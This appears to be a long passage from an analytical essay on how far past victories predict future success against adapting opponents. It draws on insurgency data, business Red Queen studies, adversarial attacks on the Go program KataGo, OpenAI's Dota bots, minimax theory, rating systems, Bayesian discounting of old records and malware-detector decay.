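Even the claim about who is gaining needs care, because coin tosses can produce a b of 0.5. If the lead rises by one for heads and falls by one for tails, its typical size after n tosses is √n. The insurgents stay mostly ahead in about half of such sequences, and Johnson and colleagues offer this as the reason only about half the provinces had enough fatal days to analyse. They accept that the mathematics is the same whether a lead comes from good luck or clever tactics. Increasingly frequent successes could therefore match the learning curve of a factory or a surgical team even if nobody had learned anything.

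The most striking result was a link between the first gap and b. Across the provinces of Afghanistan,

b = 0.91 · log₁₀ T₁ − 1.25,

which fitted very closely (R² = 0.9). A first gap of 100 days gives a b of 0.57 and a twenty-fifth gap of about 16 days, so in principle two fatal days are enough to forecast years of fighting.

Some of this regularity may come from the fitting. The equation implies that the curves for all the provinces cross near the same point, with a gap of about 24 days around the thirteenth. If the provinces had similar gaps in the middle of their records, any fitted curve that happened to start high would have to fall steeply to reach the middle. T₁ and b would then rise together even if the differences in b were mostly noise.

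Critics objected to the whole approach. *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my* calls the published version a bit of curve-fitting with almost no forecasts tested on held-back data. That is slightly harsh, since Johnson and colleagues did forecast individual provinces from a formula fitted to the others. They showed results for three provinces and reported that even their worst forecast had the right order of magnitude, though such a forecast could still be several times too high or too low. They also recommend restarting the count whenever a province departs from its curve, which is sensible for an officer in the field but makes the theory hard to prove wrong.

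The Monkey Cage's *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011) criticizes the data. The published study counted 440 fatal bomb attacks on American troops in Afghanistan, about 2 per cent of the at least 21,000 bombs that coalition forces recorded as detonated or discovered. The curve omits bombs that soldiers found in time, which were successes for the coalition. The model also leaves out civilians, whose support both sides were fighting for. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist quoted by Scientific American, suggests that the number of militants determines the pace of attacks, which is a simpler explanation than adaptation. A group that doubles in size can attack twice as often with the same methods, and this would produce the same curve as adaptation.

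The formula describes how a record changed but does little to explain why. It still gives an officer some reason not to average over the whole war. But the researchers doubt that the curve holds where opposing armies meet at an agreed time, and a strategist's campaigns are more like those battles than like roadside bombings.

### Old and recent experience in business

Data on fossils and fatal days can't separate the effects of old and new experience. William Barnett and Morten Hansen tried to separate them in a study of banks, *The Red Queen in Organizational Evolution* (1996). A bank that loses customers looks for ways to improve, and when it succeeds, its rivals lose customers and have to improve too. Banks that have faced more competition should therefore have learned more. Illinois suited such a study because state law restricted bank branches for much of the twentieth century, so most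 banks competed locally.

Barnett and Hansen found that recent experience of competition made a bank less likely to fail, while older experience made failure more likely. Facing many different generations of rivals also made failure more likely, presumably because what works against one rival may not work against another.

The harm from distant experience is what one would expect if banks, like armies, can fall into a competency trap. Suppose a bank's old way of judging loans earns $8 million a year, while a new way would earn $5 million at first and $12 million after two years of practice. A manager who compares this year's results will keep the old way, even without being stubborn or vain. The staff then get better at it, which makes the new way look even worse the following year.

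When old experience becomes a trap, a bank with more of it does worse than a bank with less, whereas experience that was merely out of date would have no effect on performance.

Barnett and Pontikes (2008), in *The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia*, built this distinction into a model of American computer makers. They measured experience in competitor-years, so a firm that has faced 100 rivals for nine years has 900. Their model of a firm's failure rate is

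failure rate = baseline × exp(aK + β_R·E_R + β_D·E_D + d·E_A).

K is the number of different rivals the firm has met. E_R is its recent experience in the present market, E_D its distant experience there, and E_A its experience in another market. The baseline covers the firm's size, its years in the market, the state of the economy and the competition it faces now. A positive coefficient raises the failure rate. If β_R were −0.5 per thousand competitor-years, for instance, a firm with a thousand competitor-years of recent experience would fail at 61 per cent of the baseline rate.

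| Coefficient | What the sign would mean |
|---|---|
| a above 0 | Adapting to many different rivals is costly |
| β_R below 0 | Recent competition helps a firm survive |
| β_D near 0 | Old experience is stale but harmless |
| β_D above 0 | The firm is in a competency trap |
| d above 0 | Experience in another market does harm in this one |

To separate recent experience from old, Barnett and Pontikes multiplied each past year's experience by 1/√δ, where δ is the number of years ago. Experience from last year counts in full, from four years ago half, and from sixteen years ago a quarter. They counted the remainder as distant experience, so the firm with 900 competitor-years has about 470 of recent experience and 430 of distant. This weighting keeps more of the old evidence than exponential discounting, which removes the same fraction every year and eventually leaves almost nothing. Barnett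 and Pontikes chose the weights in advance, following earlier studies, so their results cannot show how fast experience actually loses its value.

The sample was 2,602 firms that made general-purpose computers in the United States between the 1950s and 1994. The main test covered firms that had survived in the midrange market, for machines between the mainframe and the personal computer, and then moved into microcomputers. The estimates supported the prediction that d is positive. A history of hard competition in midrange computers made a firm more likely to fail in microcomputers.

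The estimates also supported a second prediction, that midrange makers with such a history were more likely to make the move, especially if the history was recent. Barnett and Pontikes call this a success bias. In their account, managers whose firms had survived a hard market took that as evidence that they could change, when the firm's close fit to the old market made change more dangerous. The study did not measure what managers believed, so the bias is inferred from which firms moved.

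There are other reasons for caution. Only 258 of the 2,602 firms ever sold both midrange computers and microcomputers, and some of those may have started with microcomputers. Firms may also have moved into microcomputers because their midrange business was in trouble, in which case they could already have been weak.

The distinction between recent and distant experience is even less reliable. Among microcomputer makers, the two measures had a correlation of 0.89, since every past year except the latest adds to both. In a simple regression with two such measures, that correlation more than doubles the margin of error on each one's estimated effect. Recent experience was even harder to separate from the number of rivals a firm had faced, because those two had a correlation of 0.98.

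Survivorship biases the results in the opposite direction. Firms with long experience are those that did not fail early, so on average they were probably stronger to begin with, like the sturdy lineages in the fossil example. That would make any kind of experience look protective. Survivorship may partly explain the finding that recent competition helped the Illinois banks, but the harm from old competition is harder to dismiss because survivorship would have tended to hide it.

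### How far firms resemble strategists

A firm is more like Maren's army than like Maren, because its experience lies in routines, equipment and the people it has promoted, much as the French army's did in 1940. These make a competency trap plausible. A general who moves to another army leaves most of them behind, so the business studies are better evidence of how long an army keeps using an old method than of how long a commander's judgement stays reliable.

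Maren's track record consists of wins and losses, but competitor-years count only how much rivalry a firm has been through. A firm that barely stayed open for nine years has the same score as one that dominated the market. Failure is also loosely defined, because Barnett and Pontikes counted a firm as having left the market if a much larger one bought it, even if its owners were happy with the price.

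A microcomputer maker also faced different opponents from Maren's. It had about 335 competitors at a time, and few of them would have made beating that one firm their main aim. Maren's neighbour has one main enemy and studies her closely. It has more reason to look for ways to counter her methods, so her record against it may go stale sooner than a firm's experience would. But nine years against a single neighbour could also teach her more about it than a firm learns about any of its rivals.

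The business evidence is useful despite these problems because war offers far fewer than 2,602 competitors to compare. Software can supply large numbers of contests, as in the Digital Red Queen experiment, where language models write programs that must beat their predecessors. But an AI planner in a real army would work with people trained for its earlier plans and equipment bought to carry them out. Retraining the planner would change its advice quickly, while the army might still be good only at the old method.

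## AI game players against opponents who search for their weaknesses

Games give much clearer evidence than wars on whether success against one opponent predicts success against another. The rules stay the same, and researchers can freeze a program so that only its opponent changes. If a near-perfect record then collapses, the cause is the change of opponent rather than new technology or a decline in the program.

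### A strong Go program that lost to a weak player

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. It learned by playing huge numbers of games against itself (self-play), and it searches through possible continuations before each move. With enough search, it plays far better than any human.

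Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. They released an early version of their results in 2022 and the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, in 2023. Each attacking program began with random moves and played increasingly strong versions of KataGo. It could get the output of KataGo's neural network for any position, but it could not see inside the network. In effect, the researchers were looking for a best response, the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent strategy.

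A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker exploited this by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points, and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program.

The researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired version of KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured all of it. The attacker also worked against the original KataGo, winning 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. More search reduced KataGo's losses, but at ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

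The attacker played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it. Yet for most of a typical game that KataGo lost to it, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

People could copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other strong Go programs.

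The attacking program itself did much less well against other superhuman programs, winning 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. It chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and those predictions were often wrong for these opponents. Pelrine had learned the general idea and could adjust it to a different opponent.

By 2022 enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo for three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. That record was good evidence of how KataGo does against people trying to play good Go, but it was almost useless for predicting how KataGo would do against someone looking for its mistakes.

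### Three defences that new attackers beat

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The attacker's record then went stale. It had won 97 per cent of its games against the 2022 network but won none of 50 against a network from May 2023. After the researchers trained it further against the new networks, its win rate recovered to 47 per cent, using a slightly different ring.

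Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, after KataGo had received more than twice as much of the special training. They also tested two other defences. The table combines their results with the earlier ones. The win rates don't form a trend, because the amount of search differs.

| KataGo version or defence | Attacker | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
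|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 network | Original ring attacker | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 network | Same attacker, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 network | Same attacker, trained further again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network | New "gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 network | Attacker that uses a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
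| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of neural network | Ring attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attacker, which did not use a ring, induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and of a newer ring attack to the training games in February 2024. The researchers then beat the May 2024 network with a larger, oblong ring.

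For the second defence, the researchers ran an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, they trained the defender against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved defender. The defender usually learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95 per cent of the time, and it could still beat the earlier ones. The researchers then trained a new attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds, using less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defender. This attacker won 81 per cent of games when the defender examined 512 positions a move.

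The third defence was a different type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer suspected that this made it misjudge large groups of stones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. With enough search it played at about the level of the best humans, but it still lost to ring attacks. Self-play remains a likely cause, since a program that trains only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

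The defences did make attacks harder. At 4,096 positions a move, the new attacker's win rate against the nine-round defender fell to 4 per cent, and the attacker had stopped improving. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any attack that stays the same, and suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. But the rings in the successful attacks differed in ways that hardly matter to a human player, who can defend against the next ring attack after understanding one. The trained networks seemed to learn each version separately.

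*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, cites the KataGo attack and describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which a program plays badly. MADRID doesn't need to train an attacker first, so searching for weaknesses should take less computation. The win rates in the table are for particular versions of KataGo, and a later version might resist all of these attacks.

### OpenAI's Dota players

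Dota 2 is an online game in which two teams of five players, each controlling a "hero", try to destroy the other team's base. It is closer to war than Go is, because each team sees only part of the map and everyone acts at once. The AI company OpenAI began with a bot for the one-on-one version.

OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced in August that the bot was undefeated against many top professionals. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists 27 games against six professionals within a week, of which the bot won 26. Pajkatt won the other game, in which he bought an item unusually early, and OpenAI's engineers added that purchase to the bot's training. Sumail, another of the six, lost all six of his games and called the bot unbeatable, though he won two of three games against the previous day's version.

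OpenAI then let people at a tournament play more than 1,000 games against the bot and try to beat it by any means. The players found three kinds of exploit. In one, a player lured the bot's computer-controlled soldiers into chasing him around the map until one of the bot's defensive towers fell. In another, a player used two cheap items to gain a speed advantage at the start. The third required accurate early attacks, and several players who managed it had lower ratings than most of the professionals the bot had beaten.

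OpenAI Five, the later program for the full five-a-side game, won two of three games against strong human players in August 2018. It lost the third after the audience chose its heroes, a choice OpenAI describes as adversarial. The program was equally skilled in all three games, but this time it had to play with heroes picked to make it lose.

In April 2019 the program beat the world champions, OG, two games to none. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OG tried to exploit the bots' weaknesses. OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one bot and did not know how far this was true of the newer program. To find out, OpenAI opened the newer program to the public for four days.

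*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's program won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams, or 99.4 per cent. These wins include 3,140 games that human players abandoned, sometimes before the fighting began. Without those games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent. The games used only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes and left out some items, so neither figure describes the full game.

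The program lost 42 games to 29 teams. One team won ten games, and three others won three in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). These counts are slightly inconsistent, because the other 25 teams must have won at least one game each, making at least 44 losses. The first team's ten wins were not luck. If every team had the same 0.6 per cent chance of winning each game, fewer than one team in a billion would win ten games out of a hundred.

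It is unclear whether that team had found a weakness or was just very good. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, found the result reassuring. He points out in GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* that players worked together to catalogue the program's weaknesses, but that nobody found an exploit that was easy to carry out. The first human win came after 459 games.

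This is decent evidence that OpenAI Five was harder to exploit than the one-on-one bot. Its training was also more varied, since it played a fifth of its games against older versions of itself and OpenAI randomised the heroes and items. But people had only four days to look for weaknesses, while KataGo's weaknesses went undiscovered through three years of public use until researchers trained programs to find them.

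### How an average hides a repeatable defeat

An average win rate depends on how often each kind of opponent turns up. Suppose a program wins a share w of its games against ordinary opponents and a share u against opponents who know its weakness. If a share q of its games are against opponents who know, its average is

(1 − q)w + qu.

If w is 99 per cent and u is 3 per cent, the average is 99 per cent when nobody knows the weakness. If one opponent in 200 knows it, the average is 98.5 per cent, a drop that an analyst could easily mistake for chance. If half of all opponents exploit it, the average falls to 51 per cent, although the program hasn't changed.

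The average is the right forecast for an opponent picked at random, but an enemy who goes to war with General Maren may have chosen to fight her because it found a way to beat her. The only relevant figure against that enemy is u, and a long record may contain no games from which to estimate it.

This kind of search would be harder in war than in Go. Researchers could run KataGo as often as they liked, and the rules of Go determined exactly who had won. An enemy who wanted to train an attacker against an AI strategist would need a copy of the strategist and an accurate simulation of war, and the simulation might be harder to get. Still, Pelrine studied the attacker's games and then defeated other people's bots without a copy or a simulation, so an enemy might do well with a method that someone else had found.

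### A strategy that no opponent can wear down

A defender of track records could reply that KataGo had the wrong kind of strategy. Some strategies have no weakness for an opponent to find. They exist in any two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, if the rules are fixed and each side has a finite number of options.

Suppose Maren can raid either the neighbour's railway or its depots, and the neighbour can guard only one. Her chances of success are as follows.

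| | Neighbour guards the railway | Neighbour guards the depots |
|---|---|---|
| Maren raids the railway | 20% | 80% |
| Maren raids the depots | 60% | 40% |

If Maren always raids the railway, she succeeds 80 per cent of the time until the neighbour moves its guards there, and 20 per cent afterwards.

She could instead choose at random, as in Morse and Kimball's game of measures and countermeasures, raiding the railway with probability p and the depots otherwise. Her chance of success is then 0.2p + 0.6(1 − p) if the neighbour guards the railway and 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) if it guards the depots. Both equal 50 per cent when p is 0.25. Even if the neighbour knows her exact proportions, it cannot push her success rate below 50 per cent.

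Her random mixture is called a minimax strategy, and the 50 per cent it secures is the value of the game. In general, if the two sides choose options i and j with probabilities pᵢ and qⱼ, and aᵢⱼ is the first side's result, the value is

v = maxₚ min_q Σᵢⱼ pᵢqⱼaᵢⱼ.

The first side picks the mixture whose worst result, v, is best. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the second side also has a mixture that holds the first to exactly v. Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of guaranteeing this value. Wang and colleagues define it as how much a best response achieves above the minimax value, so each successful attack on KataGo sets a lower bound on its exploitability.

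The argument is correct, so a record doesn't have to go stale just because opponents adapt. Over enough games, a minimax player's average result stays at or above the value of the game. But a minimax player can have a worse record than a more predictable one until opponents adapt. Before the neighbour adapts, a general who always raids the railway has an 80 per cent record and one who mixes her raids has 50 per cent, so a government that promoted on results alone would choose the general who is easier to beat.

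Computers can find good approximations to minimax strategies in some games. Tseng and colleagues mention counterfactual regret minimisation, which programmers have used to beat professional poker players, and another method that has been applied to the board game Stratego. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for anyone to compute optimal play. An idealised form of self-play would eventually reach an unexploitable strategy, but KataGo's actual training did not. OpenAI Five had a 99.4 per cent win record, but a version that OpenAI retrained from scratch over two months beat it more than 98 per cent of the time, so it too was far from perfect play.

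War departs from the conditions of the guarantee in several ways, including changes in the available actions. Suppose the neighbour buys drones that can watch the railway and the depots at the same time, cutting Maren's chance of success to 20 per cent at the railway and 30 per cent at the depots. Her old mixture now succeeds 27.5 per cent of the time, and even the best new one succeeds only 30 per cent of the time. The old guarantee of 50 per cent no longer holds because it covered only the choices in the table.

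An opponent can also take options away. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) examines programs that learned simple poker games by self-play and then faced an adversary that could block some of their choices. In one game, the program had learned by a method meant to approach an unexploitable strategy, but its average reward fell from −0.06 to −1.9 as the adversary learned which choices to block.

The two sides in a war also share some interests, since both may prefer an early settlement to a long, ruinous war. Suppose a settlement is worth 5 to each side and a fight to the finish is worth -10. If the neighbour can force a fight to the finish, Maren can guarantee herself no better than -10. That guarantee is of little use, because almost any record would satisfy it. A war may also have more than two sides, as when Napoleon's enemies coordinated their armies under the Trachenberg Plan.

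Finally, no one can compute the equilibrium of a war, the pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own. Maren's calculation needed four exact probabilities, which a real general doesn't know. If the general estimates them from past campaigns, those estimates can go stale like any other evidence.

### Why a single rating can mislead

A rating tries to sum up a player's results in one number. In the Elo system, used in chess, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

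1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Ratings like this assume that strength is transitive, which means that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. Suppose instead that raiders beat a siege army, the siege army beats a fortress army, and the fortress army beats the raiders, each 90 per cent of the time. If all three meet equally often, each wins half its battles and they all get the same rating. The ratings then predict an even chance in every battle, when one side actually has a 90 per cent chance of winning.

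No other set of ratings could work, because the raiders would have to rank above the siege army, the siege army above the fortress army, and the fortress army above the raiders. More battles would make the ratings more precise but no better at predicting the next battle. Giving old results less weight wouldn't help either, since the circle would remain even if all the battles were recent.

The ratings would also change if some armies met more often than others, just as Maren's win rate fell when her enemies retreated to the mountains.

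According to Wang and colleagues, *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) argues that games such as Go become more transitive as skill increases, meaning that such circles are less common among strong players. If so, ratings should predict results well among the best players, and a program as strong as KataGo should lose to very few weaker players.

Wang and colleagues dispute this for Go because their attacker completes a circle. It beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, but most amateurs can beat the attacker. However, the attacker isn't highly skilled by any ordinary standard, so circles could still be rare among players who are all good at Go. That would help someone forecast KataGo's next result only if they knew the next opponent would be a good player in the ordinary sense.

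### Training against a history of opponents

The Go studies suggest that a program needs varied opponents to become hard to beat. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Digital Red Queen*, using Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more small programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to make the others crash while it keeps running. Instructions and data are stored together, so a warrior can overwrite an opponent's code or copy itself elsewhere.

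A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them. The researchers tested each new version in battle and kept the best warrior of each behavioural type, so that the search did not settle too early on one approach. They started with fixed targets, running 1,000 steps of this process against each of 294 human-written warriors to evolve an opponent that would beat it.

Almost all of the human-written warriors (96.3 per cent) lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but a single evolved warrior could defeat or tie with only 27.9 per cent of them on average. Most had learned to beat their target without becoming good at Core War overall. A general who had all of these methods could beat or hold almost any of those rivals, but she would first have to work out which method suited each enemy.

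The researchers then ran the process in rounds, starting from 96 human-written warriors. In each round the language model evolved a new warrior against earlier champions, which did not change. Some runs used only the latest champion, and others used as many as ten. To measure generality, the researchers pitted each new champion against 317 human-written warriors and recorded the share it defeated or tied.

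Average generality rose over the rounds, even when the only opponent was the latest champion. Raising the number of past champions used as opponents from one to ten cut the number of circles like the one among the three armies by 77 per cent. One warrior from these runs defeated 80 per cent of the human-written warriors and defeated or tied with 85 per cent. Kumar and colleagues chose it as an example of a strong performer, so it is not typical.

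The warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, though their code stayed just as varied. The effect was weak and appeared only in the average over many runs, but it suggests that Core War rewards one general-purpose way of fighting. Real war may have no such method, in which case experience against many enemies would transfer less well.

The variety of opponents in a track record can matter more than its length. Suppose one method in ten is general and beats 84 per cent of possible opponents, while the rest are narrow and beat 28 per cent. Suppose also that a method either always beats a particular opponent or never does. Five wins against the same opponent are then no more evidence than one win. They triple the odds that the method is general, raising the chance from 10 per cent to 25. Five wins against five opponents picked at random multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, raising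 the chance to 96 per cent.

Real results are less clear-cut. Luck and skill vary from one campaign to the next, so repeated wins against one enemy do add some evidence. But they may add even less than in this example if the strategist developed the method against that enemy. In Core War, a warrior's victory over the target it had evolved to beat was no evidence that it could beat other warriors.

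Experience against varied opponents has limits too. Nobody wrote the 317 human warriors to beat the evolved ones, so the results show how well a warrior does against unfamiliar opponents that have not studied it. The KataGo defender that went through nine rounds could beat every earlier attacker, but a new attacker still won 81 per cent of games against it at moderate search. If Maren had beaten five different enemies, that would be good evidence about a sixth that had never heard of her, but much weaker evidence about one that had spent a year studying her campaigns.

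## How much to discount an old record

A government that expects the enemy to have studied General Maren's campaigns should trust her old victories less, but it still has to decide how much less. One way is to count each past result as a fraction of a new one. The fraction, or weight, depends on the half-life of evidence, H, which is the time after which a past result gets half the weight of a new one:

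w = 2^(−age/H).

If H is five years, a five-year-old victory counts as half a victory and a ten-year-old one as a quarter.

### Ten wins in twenty years

General Tarn, an invented colleague of Maren's, has fought a campaign every two years and won all ten. The first was twenty years ago and the latest two years ago.

Suppose that, before seeing any results, a forecaster considers every winning rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely (a uniform prior). Bayes' rule then puts the chance of winning the next campaign at

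(wins + 1) / (campaigns + 2).

The prior has the same effect as one imaginary win and one imaginary defeat. Without discounting, Tarn's chance is 11/12, or 0.92.

The forecaster discounts the record by replacing each win with a weight that halves every five years. From the latest win to the first, the weights are 0.76, 0.57, 0.44, 0.33, 0.25, 0.19, 0.14, 0.11, 0.08 and 0.06. They add up to 2.9, so the ten old wins count about as much as three new ones, and the chance of another win is 3.9/4.9, or 0.80.

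The table repeats this for other half-lives. The fourth column gives the winning rate that Tarn exceeds with 95 per cent probability, and the last gives the forecast if he loses a campaign today.

| Half-life | Sum of weights | Chance of winning the next campaign | Rate exceeded with 95% probability | Chance after a new defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 10 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 20 years | 7.0 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
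| 10 years | 5.0 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 5 years | 2.9 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 2 years | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 6 months | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.35 |

Cutting the half-life from twenty years to five lowers the forecast by 9 points and the figure in the fourth column by 22. The shorter half-life reduces certainty more than it reduces the forecast, so a government that looks only at the forecast will underestimate its effect.

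The forecast falls towards 0.5 only because the prior is one win in two imaginary campaigns. If his army wins 80 per cent of its campaigns no matter who commands, the prior should be 1.6 wins in two, and the forecast with a half-life of six months is then 0.81.

### When conditions change all at once

Half-life weighting reduces the weight of every victory a little each year. Conditions can also stay the same for years and then change suddenly, for example when an enemy buys modern air defences. If such changes occur at a constant rate of h per year, the probability that a result is still relevant after t years is e^(−ht).

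Both models give the same average weight if h = 0.693/H (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). A half-life of five years corresponds to an h of 0.139, or about a 13 per cent chance of a change in any one year.

Gradual and sudden change can leave a record with the same average value but lead to different forecasts. With gradual fading, Tarn's ten wins count as 2.9 new ones. With sudden changes, there is a 24 per cent chance that conditions have changed since his last campaign, which would make all ten wins irrelevant, and a 6 per cent chance that nothing has changed for twenty years and all ten count in full. The average is still 2.9, but averaging the forecasts over every possible date of the last change gives a forecast of 0.72 instead of 0.80, because the first few relevant wins raise a forecast much more than later ones do.

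The wins also give some information about when conditions changed. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that tracks the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. Before each new result, the run either grows by one or drops to zero, and the method assigns a probability to each possible length. Applied to Tarn, it gives a forecast of 0.75. Ten straight wins make a change during those years less likely, so the chance that all ten still count rises from 6 to 24 per cent. The chance of a change since his last campaign stays at 24 per cent, because he has not fought since.

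The distinction between gradual and sudden loss of relevance matters even more to a government with several commanders. Suppose ten generals all earned their records five years ago, and the half-life is five years. If the records fade gradually, each keeps half its weight. If one new technology can make them all irrelevant at once, there is an even chance that all ten records are still good and an even chance that none is, and dividing the army among the ten generals would not protect it against that risk.

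A forecaster who knows when conditions changed should use that date to decide how much older results count. If the enemy bought its air defences three years ago and they changed the war completely, only Tarn's latest win counts, and his chance of winning next time is 2/3.

### How Glicko treats inactive players

Chess organisers have a similar problem with players who stop competing. The Elo system treats every rating as equally precise. In the 1990s the statistician Mark Glickman invented the Glicko system, which adds a measure of uncertainty to each rating, called the ratings deviation (RD). A player's true strength is probably within two RDs of the rating.

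Glickman, in *Glicko-boost*, gives the original rule for the passage of time. After each month, the new RD is

√(RD² + c²),

up to a maximum of 350. The constant c sets how fast uncertainty grows. The rating itself does not change while a player is inactive.

Suppose a player has a rating of 1900 and an RD of 50, and c is 20, close to what Glickman's worked example for chess implies. After two years without a game, the RD is √(50² + 24 × 20²), or 110, and the likely range widens from about 1800–2000 to about 1680–2120. The player's expected score against an opponent whose rating is known to be exactly 1700 falls only from 76 to 75 per cent. But a loss to that opponent would lower the player's rating by about 49 points instead of 11, so new results quickly outweigh the old record. With the same c, the RD would reach 350 after 25 years without a game.

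The rating doesn't change because Glicko assumes that strength follows a random walk, so it is as likely to rise as to fall. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) uses the same assumption in a newer system for correspondence chess. In each period, expected strength stays the same and the variance of strength grows by a fixed amount, τ². *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) points out that if τ is zero, strength never changes and old games never lose value.

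Other rating systems do lower the estimate. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) describes a damped random walk, in which a player's estimated skill declines when they don't play. Glickman prefers the ordinary random walk, partly because damping makes inactive players' estimates drift.

His choice seems fair for a chess player on holiday, whose rivals are mostly busy with other opponents, but less so for Tarn if his neighbour has spent the last two years studying him. In that case, the forecaster should lower the estimate as well as widen the uncertainty.

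To allow for sudden changes, Glicko's successor also increases uncertainty after a series of results that do not fit the rating (Glickman, 2000, *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*). A few surprising defeats therefore make the next result count for more.

### Malware detectors and TESSERACT

Computer security has many more results with known dates than war does, and they also come from contests against opponents who are trying to win. Writers of malware (harmful software) change their programs to get past detectors, so a detector trained on last year's apps has a track record against opponents who have since adapted.

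*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested three Android malware detectors on 129,728 apps. Researchers usually shuffle apps from all years before dividing them into training and test sets, so a detector can learn from apps newer than those it is tested on. *TESSERACT* instead trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

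They summarised the monthly scores with a measure called area under time, or AUT. If f(k) is the score in month k and there are N months,

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) · Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Three monthly scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 give an AUT of 0.55, and so would a steady score of 0.55. Like an average weight, the AUT can therefore hide a collapse.

| Detector | F1, shuffled apps | AUT over 24 months |
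|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

The third detector, which used deep learning, had the highest AUT of the three, at 0.64. MaMaDroid would have ranked first on the scores in the detectors' original papers, but its published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a test in which 86 per cent of the apps were malware. The real share is roughly 10 per cent. Pendlebury and colleagues used the realistic share for both columns of the table, so the inflated share of malware doesn't explain MaMaDroid's fall from 0.83 to 0.32.

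The finding that the deep-learning detector aged better did not last either. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) used 259,230 apps and tested for four years instead of two. Drebin's AUT was 0.50 and the deep-learning detector's was 0.49.

Drebin's performance declined unevenly. Its AUT was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in both the third and the fourth. Its quarterly score stayed at about 0.75 for nine months, fell to 0.31 early in the third year, recovered to 0.55 and ended at 0.14, below the 0.18 that a detector would score on this mix of apps by labeling them all malware.

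A halving time fitted to such a record depends heavily on which quarter the analyst stops at. Comparing the first quarter with the second-to-last gives a halving time of nearly eight years. Extending the comparison by one quarter shortens it to about a year and a half.

Opponents did not cause the whole decline. *DRMD* (2025) distinguishes malware that adapts to evade detection from harmless apps that change because developers add features. A detector can lose accuracy for either reason.

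Even small amounts of new evidence helped a great deal. When Pendlebury and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on all the new apps, nearly 72,000 in total, its AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.82. Retraining on only the 709 apps that Drebin classified with the least confidence raised it to 0.71, which was more than half of the improvement with 1 per cent of the labelling.

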